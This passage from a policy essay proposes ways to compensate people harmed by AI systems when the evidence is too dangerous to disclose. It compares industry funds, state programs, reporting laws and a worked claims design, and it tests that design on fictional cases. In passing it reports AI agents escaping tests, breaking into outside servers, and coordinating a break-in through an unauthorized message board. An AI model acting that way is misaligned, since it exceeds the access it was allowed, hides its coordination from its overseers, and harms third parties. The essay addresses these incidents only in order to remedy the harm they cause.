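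A lawsuit might also fail because the evidence is too dangerous to disclose, although the proposal wasn't about secrecy. A fund could employ a few people with security clearances to read the evidence, then pay the claimant without showing it to a court or the other developers.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers harms that cross borders, including those too large for any one country to handle. A victim may live in a country with weak courts and little insurance, far from the company that trained the model. Tran finds useful features in vaccine and nuclear compensation schemes, such as pooled funds and liability without fault, but doubts that countries racing to develop AI will easily agree to an international scheme. A national fund that covered everyone harmed by that country's developers, wherever the victims lived, could start sooner.

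How the fund raises money affects both its size and its secrecy. Suppose the industry sells $200 billion of AI services a year and pays a levy of 0.1%:

$200 billion × 0.001 = $200 million a year

An industry fund of $200 million a year would pay $100,000 each to 2,000 people a year, before running costs. That would be enough to compensate sick data labelers and the victims of most break-ins, but a pandemic would exhaust it. AI companies could raise far more by promising to contribute after a disaster, as nuclear operators do.

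A steady levy protects secrecy better than a charge after an attack. If developers pay the same rate every year, a payment from the fund reveals little. If they all receive a large bill after an attack, they will know that something serious happened and want to know what. A fund could use a steady levy for ordinary claims and charge developers afterward for disasters, which are too large to hide anyway.

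### Would a fund make developers careless?

The main objection to an industry fund is that a developer has less reason to be careful if its competitors share the cost of its mistakes. With ten equal contributors, a developer that causes $100 million of damage pays only $10 million of it. A cap weakens the incentive further, because developers don't pay for damage above it.

The threat of a lawsuit already does little to deter harms when the evidence is too hazardous to disclose, because developers have little to fear from victims who don't know they were harmed or can't get the evidence. But this isn't a reason to replace lawsuits when victims can prove their claims.

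An industry fund could also charge riskier developers more, as car insurers do with drivers. But insurers have long records of car accidents and very few records of harm from AI. The fund could begin with things it can measure, such as how often a developer's agents escape from tests and whether the developer keeps complete logs. But if a developer pays more for each escape it reports, it has a reason to look less hard for them. To counter this, the fund would have to charge much more for an escape that somebody else discovered.

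Sharing costs can also make companies watch each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, partly because they knew an accident at one plant could hurt every operator. AI developers compete more directly than power companies, so they may be less willing to let rivals inspect their work.

The best option is for the fund to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer if it was careless. The fund's cleared lawyers could read evidence that the victim can't see, and the victim wouldn't have to wait for the lawsuit to end. This works only if the fund is willing to sue its own contributors, so developers shouldn't control its board.

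### When the state should pay

The case for a state program is strongest when the government ordered the work. If an intelligence agency has a company build a classified AI system and the system injures someone, the agency chose to take that risk on the public's behalf. The company may have a government contractor defense, and the state secrets privilege may end the lawsuit anyway, so the victim probably won't be compensated unless the state pays.

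Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department already reimburses its contractors for damages from a nuclear accident, as it did for the companies that had run the Hanford plutonium plant. This protects victims if a contractor goes bankrupt, but it also removes much of the contractor's financial incentive to be careful. The government can partly restore that incentive by fining contractors that break nuclear safety rules.

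If a company did the work for its own profit and the government only ordered it to keep the details secret, the government should pay what the victim could probably have won in court and recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. The company caused the injury, but the government took away the victim's means of proving it. Inventors already have a right to compensation for losses from a secrecy order, and an injured person has at least as good a claim.

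Taxpayers have reason to object to a broader program. Tran questions whether the public should insure private AI companies when AI's benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccines. A company might also seek government work, or encourage officials to classify its mistakes, if that moved the cost to the state. Recovering money from careless companies would reduce that temptation.

State funding doesn't guarantee generous decisions either. Injuries from covid vaccines fall under a separate, federally funded program for emergencies. Claimants must file within a year of vaccination and meet a demanding standard of proof, and they can't appeal to a court. By mid-2025 people had filed about 14,000 claims related to covid, and the program had paid fewer than 100. Many of the others may have been weak or late, but without court appeals there is little outside check on the program's decisions.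 A program that relied on secret evidence would need an outside check even more.

### What developers have to report, and to whom

None of these routes helps people who don't know that AI harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some into law. California, New York and Illinois all include incident reporting in their laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

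| | What developers report | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, as enacted in 2025 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, theft of a model that leads to injury, and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
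| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's definition is narrow enough that a developer might not have to report an agent that breaks into a company and copies its files, because no one was killed or injured. California will publish yearly summaries without identifying details, and the public can't obtain the individual reports through a records request. The EU also requires its officials to protect confidential information. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

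None of these three laws requires a developer to tell the people it harmed. Data breach laws require notice, but mostly from the organization that held the data, and that organization can't tell its employees or customers about a break-in it hasn't detected.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of digital products to report serious security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also inform affected users, but an organization that a developer's agent breaks into is often not the developer's user, so it may never be told about the break-in.

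The draft SAFE AI Act would add a federal reporting duty, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors are still taking suggestions, so they could require developers to notify victims as well as the government. They could also let the regulator delay a notice, but only for a fixed time while engineers fix the weakness.

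### Which route suits which claim

A lawsuit is best when the evidence is safe to share or soon will be, as with most break-ins. An industry fund is better when a private developer caused the harm and the evidence will stay dangerous to share. The state should pay when it ordered the work, and should at least pay first when it ordered only the secrecy.

| | Suing the developer | Industry fund | State program |
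|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years | Months if the conditions are simple, years if causation is in dispute | The same, but also depends on staffing and renewal by legislators |
| Deterrence | Strong if victims know whom to sue and can prove it | Weak unless the fund charges by risk or recovers money from careless developers | Weak unless the state recovers money from developers and charges the agency responsible |
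| Secrecy | The court usually needs the evidence, and in the US the government can end the case | Cleared staff can read the evidence, but a sudden charge may reveal an incident | Cleared officials can read everything, but may be judging their own government |
| Cost | High legal fees for each claim | A levy, which customers probably pay in the end | Taxpayers pay |
| Who bears the risk of insolvency | The victim, unless the developer is insured | Other developers up to any cap, then the victim | Taxpayers, though legislators may stop the funding |

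## A worked design for compensating secret AI harms

The compensation program below is an illustration, and the two cases that test it are fictional. An independent claims office runs the program, and developers fund it through a steady levy. If the government ordered the work, it pays instead. Insurers could take on some of the smaller claims because private insurance, as Tran notes, works best when victims and their losses are easy to identify.

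### The steps

1. Open a case on credible evidence from anyone, and order the developer to preserve its logs. Outsiders exposed some of what OpenAI's agents did, so the program can't depend on developers to report themselves.
2. Notify everyone the AI system may have harmed, normally within 30 days. The notice gives the date, the likely effect and instructions for claiming, but no dangerous details. The office searches for victims itself, since a single librarian found more mustard gas veterans than the VA did.
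3. Ask claimants only for facts they can know, such as what failed, when, and what it cost them. Downwinders, who can rely on family papers, have won more often under RECA than test participants.
4. Give the secret evidence to a cleared examiner who works for neither the developer nor any agency involved. A cleared representative argues for the claimant. The Energy Department likewise has no say in weapons workers' claims.
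5. Presume causation if the developer failed to keep adequate logs or withholds them without a good reason. The Special Exposure Cohort does the same for workers whose doses nobody can estimate.
6. Pay a flat sum within six weeks and assess larger losses later. Claimants waive nothing that depends on facts the office is still hiding, unlike Frank Olson's family in 1976.
7. Allow each side one appeal to a cleared panel, and keep paying while a developer appeals. Otherwise a developer could keep appealing, as the Energy Department has at Hanford. If the office misses its own deadline, it approves the claim automatically.
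8. Publish methods, approval rates and yearly totals, and show cleared auditors the rest. The weapons workers' program sends each dose estimate to the claimant and publishes its methods and assumptions, according to the regulation in eCFR.
9. Review the secrecy every 90 days. An outside reviewer releases each withheld fact unless someone shows that it is still dangerous, so that secrecy doesn't drag on as it did after Britain's Afghan data leak.

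### Four hundred outages

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that unexpectedly reaches the internet. For five weeks, the agent enters outside organizations' servers through a flaw in widely used software and crashes some of the servers. The software's maker needs three months to fix the flaw, and criminals could exploit it if anyone published it sooner. During those five weeks, organizations that use the software have 400 outages instead of the usual 300.

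The agent therefore caused about 100 of the 400, so each outage has a 25% chance of being due to the agent. The office could respond in four ways, with a full payment of $50,000:

| Rule | Total paid | Victims paid, out of 100 | Paid for unrelated outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the probability is at least 50% | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Presume that the agent caused every outage | $20 million | 100 | $15 million |
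| Pay everyone 25% of the full amount | $5 million | 100, but only $12,500 each | $3.75 million |
| Have an examiner check the logs | $5.25 million | 95 | $500,000 |

The last row assumes that the examiner identifies 95 of the 100 true cases and wrongly approves 10 of the other 300. That makes 105 payments of $50,000. The five victims the examiner misses get nothing unless they appeal.

Before the cost of checking claims, using an examiner instead of the presumption saves $14.75 million, or about $36,900 for each of the 400 claims. Examination is cheaper overall if checking a claim costs less than that. Proportional payment is cheaper still, but three-quarters of the money goes to organizations the agent never harmed, and real victims get a quarter of what they are due.

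One of the 400 is a county library whose catalog was down for two days. The library had blamed an old hard drive. After receiving the notice, it sends the office the time of the outage, the server's internet address and the repair bill. The examiner finds that the agent filled the server's disk eleven minutes before the catalog failed, and approves the claim. The library learns that an AI agent caused the outage and which company was testing it, but not yet how the agent got in.

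A freight company whose claim is refused gets a letter explaining that the logs for that day are complete and show no contact with the addresses it listed. The company can respond to that, perhaps by naming a server it left off the form.

An examiner should approve a claim only if the log records the agent doing something that could have caused the outage, shortly before it happened. Contact alone shouldn't be enough. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An examiner who approved every address in such a log would pay thousands of organizations that had lost nothing.

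### If the logs are poor

Now suppose the developer kept logs for only three of the five weeks, and the outages were spread evenly. The examiner can check 240 claims, of which 60 are true. At the same error rates, the examiner approves 57 true claims and 6 false ones. The office presumes that the agent caused the other 160 outages:

(57 + 6 + 160) × $50,000 = $11.15 million

This pays 97 of the 100 victims, at $5.9 million more than with full logs. The office should charge the extra to the developer.

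If a fire had destroyed the logs through no fault of the developer's, that charge would be unfair, and proportional payment would be better for the 160 unrecorded outages. It would cost $2 million instead of $8 million, although it would underpay the real victims.

### If the developer holds the logs

The examiner can only be as accurate as the records, and a developer could leave out the worst of them or miss some by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

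Even that voluntary search missed one of four break-ins until an outsider needed the files. The examiner should therefore decide what to search and run the search. It also helps to check the developer's logs against outages that victims have already traced to the agent using their own records. If 19 of 20 such outages appear in the logs, the logs are probably fairly complete, but if only 12 appear, they aren't.

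The total number of outages provides another check on the logs. If outages happen independently, a normal count of 300 typically varies by about 17, the square root of 300. The agent therefore probably caused between 65 and 135 of the 400 outages, so if the logs confirm only 40, they are probably incomplete. An unusual storm or a faulty software update could also explain the gap, so the developer should get a chance to account for it. If it can't, the office should presume that the agent caused all 400.

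That threat makes hiding records a bad bet. Complete logs cost the developer $5.25 million. Suppose it hides enough of them that the examiner approves only 40 claims, costing $2 million, but would have to pay $20 million if caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the expected cost is:

$2 million × (1 − *p*) + $20 million × *p*

This exceeds $5.25 million once *p* is above about 18%. A developer that also fears bad publicity would need even better odds of escaping detection.

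### A chemist who may not name the chemical

The second case has only one victim, a chemist working as a contractor. A developer pays her to test in a laboratory whether some of its model's instructions for making toxic compounds work. A seal fails, she inhales vapor, and she develops a chronic lung disease. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell anyone what she was making or for whom.

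The program's law overrides the agreement for anything the chemist tells the office, her representative or a cleared doctor. She asks for a secure interview, and she shouldn't have to persuade anyone that she needs one. NIOSH arranges them for any weapons worker who believes one is necessary. Cold War Patriots reports that weapons workers get a copy of their interview so they can correct it. The chemist could read hers in the secure room.

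A reviewer then writes a version for her own doctor. It might say that she inhaled a vapor that scars the small airways, give the date and the likely dose, and recommend tests. If her treatment depends on the exact compound, a cleared specialist can advise the doctor. She also needs to know that she can safely repeat the approved wording. The Department of Energy promises the program's staff that it won't act against anyone who relied on its secrecy decision, even if it later reverses that decision. The developer and the laboratory should make her the same promise.

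The examiner has no normal rate to compare her with, and so relies on the laboratory's accident record, her medical tests and her account. If the laboratory kept no record, the office presumes the exposure happened as she describes, provided her illness is consistent with her account.

At the rates the weapons workers' program uses, she would receive $50,000 for a 20% impairment and $30,000 for two years in which she lost more than half her wages. The office pays $50,000 when it accepts the claim and the remaining $30,000 after assessing her losses. It also starts paying for her treatment as soon as she has a diagnosis and some evidence of the accident. It can later recover the money from the laboratory or the developer if either was careless.

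### What cleared outsiders can check

Both cases depend on outsiders reading records that a company won't publish, which some outsiders already do. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it has given a team from METR the kind of access its employees have, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

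The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it. A claims office needs at least the same right to disclose, and no developer should have a veto over its decisions.

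Outsiders have also investigated an actual harm. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied how OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The investigators did not decide what anyone was owed, but a cleared examiner would need many of the same skills.

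Even a good examiner can't yet be certain that a company has handed over everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest matched best practice in January 2026 and relies heavily on what the company provides. Only the highest would rule out significant deception, and they judged that the top two levels weren't yet feasible. The program therefore needs a presumption as well as an examiner.

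Evaluators who hold secrets become targets. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A claims office with details of unfixed flaws from several developers would be a more valuable target. Its examiners should read the most dangerous files where they are stored and take away only their own conclusions.

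### Proving a fact without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

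The method works for software flaws. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) proved that older versions of real programs contained well-known flaws, without revealing how to exploit them. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) used such a proof for a new discovery, a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. They published an estimate of the computing resources the attack would take and a proof of the estimate, but withheld the attack itself.

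In the outage case, the developer could prove to the library that a serious flaw exists, so the library wouldn't have to take the examiner's word that there was a reason for secrecy. But the proof might have to name the software, which would help criminals find the flaw. And because the proof shows only that a program ran correctly on the data somebody gave it, it wouldn't show that the agent had used the flaw on the library's server, or that the developer's logs were complete.

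The proofs can also fail. Trail of Bits, a security firm, exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's result. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in proof systems already in use. The systems' makers have since patched all of them. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs shift trust from experts to software and don't replace eventual disclosure.

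Proving what an AI model did takes much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a particular model produced a particular output, which could help expose a forged log. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once instead of starting again for each word. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concluded in April that such proofs still took far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It discusses secure hardware as an alternative. This hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip and certifies which program ran, but users have to trust the chip.

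A simpler tool could match claims with logs. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes that governments use hashes to compare their secret stockpiles of software flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it is hard to recover the data from the code. The library and the developer could each calculate a hash from the server's address and the hour of the outage. If the hashes matched, both would know that the agent had contacted that server in that hour, without either showing the other its records.

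Ordinary hashes wouldn't be safe enough, because the most common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer can try them all. The office would have to mix in a secret key. A match would prove only that the agent had contacted an organization, so an examiner would still have to work out what the agent did. Hashes could help most with finding victims, because thousands of organizations could use them to check, before anyone files a claim, whether an agent had contacted them.

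### Objections

Secrecy makes fraud easier, since outsiders can't check who got paid or why. However, when the logs are good, a dishonest claimant has to guess the time and place of an event recorded in a file they can't see. Fraud by insiders is harder to stop, but cleared auditors could recheck a random sample of approvals. If 10 of the 105 approvals were wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. Claims under the presumption are the easiest to fake, because nobody compares them with a log, so the office should require independent evidence of the outage, such as a hosting company's record.

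An examiner may come to sympathize with the developers or agencies whose secrets they read every day. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that companies be prevented from shopping for a friendly auditor. The office could apply the same rules to examiners and assign them to claims at random. It could also test them by mixing in old claims whose correct answers it already knows. An examiner who wrongly refused many of those would need to be retrained or replaced. A refused claimant still wouldn't get the full reasons, which is unfair, but would have a representative who has read the file, which the Groom Lake workers did not have.

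Payments might reveal the flaw if 105 organizations that use the same software each receive $50,000. Paying them alongside other claimants would hide that pattern, but the notices are a bigger risk, because they go to hundreds of organizations and some will talk. Before sending them, the office should ask the software's maker for a temporary defense, such as switching off one feature, and include it in the notice among other routine precautions. If no temporary defense exists, a short delay with a fixed end is justified. For a flaw that nobody can fix, such as the design of a pathogen, the office would have to pay by broad category, such as everyone who caught a certain illness in a certain city.

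Developers will be tempted to call embarrassing facts hazardous, as American officials did with the plutonium injections. The program should therefore make developers show how a hostile reader could use each fact they want kept secret. The method of entry would pass that test until organizations had installed a fix, but the developer's name, the number of victims and an engineer's ignored warning would not. The reviewer should publish how many secrecy requests each developer makes and how many are rejected, and should fine developers that make requests in bad faith. Some cases will still be hard to judge, because a fact can be both embarrassing and dangerous.

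Finally, many victims want the truth more than money. A claimant should be able to refuse payment and still get a finding about who caused the harm and whether they were careless. In the outage case, most of the remaining secrets can be disclosed soon. Trail of Bits says current best practice is to wait 30 days after a fix is available before publishing the technical details, so the library could get a full account about four months after the developer discovered the flaw. The chemist may never be allowed to publish the instructions she tested, but she can learn why the seal failed, who knew it was faulty, and whether anyone has replaced it.
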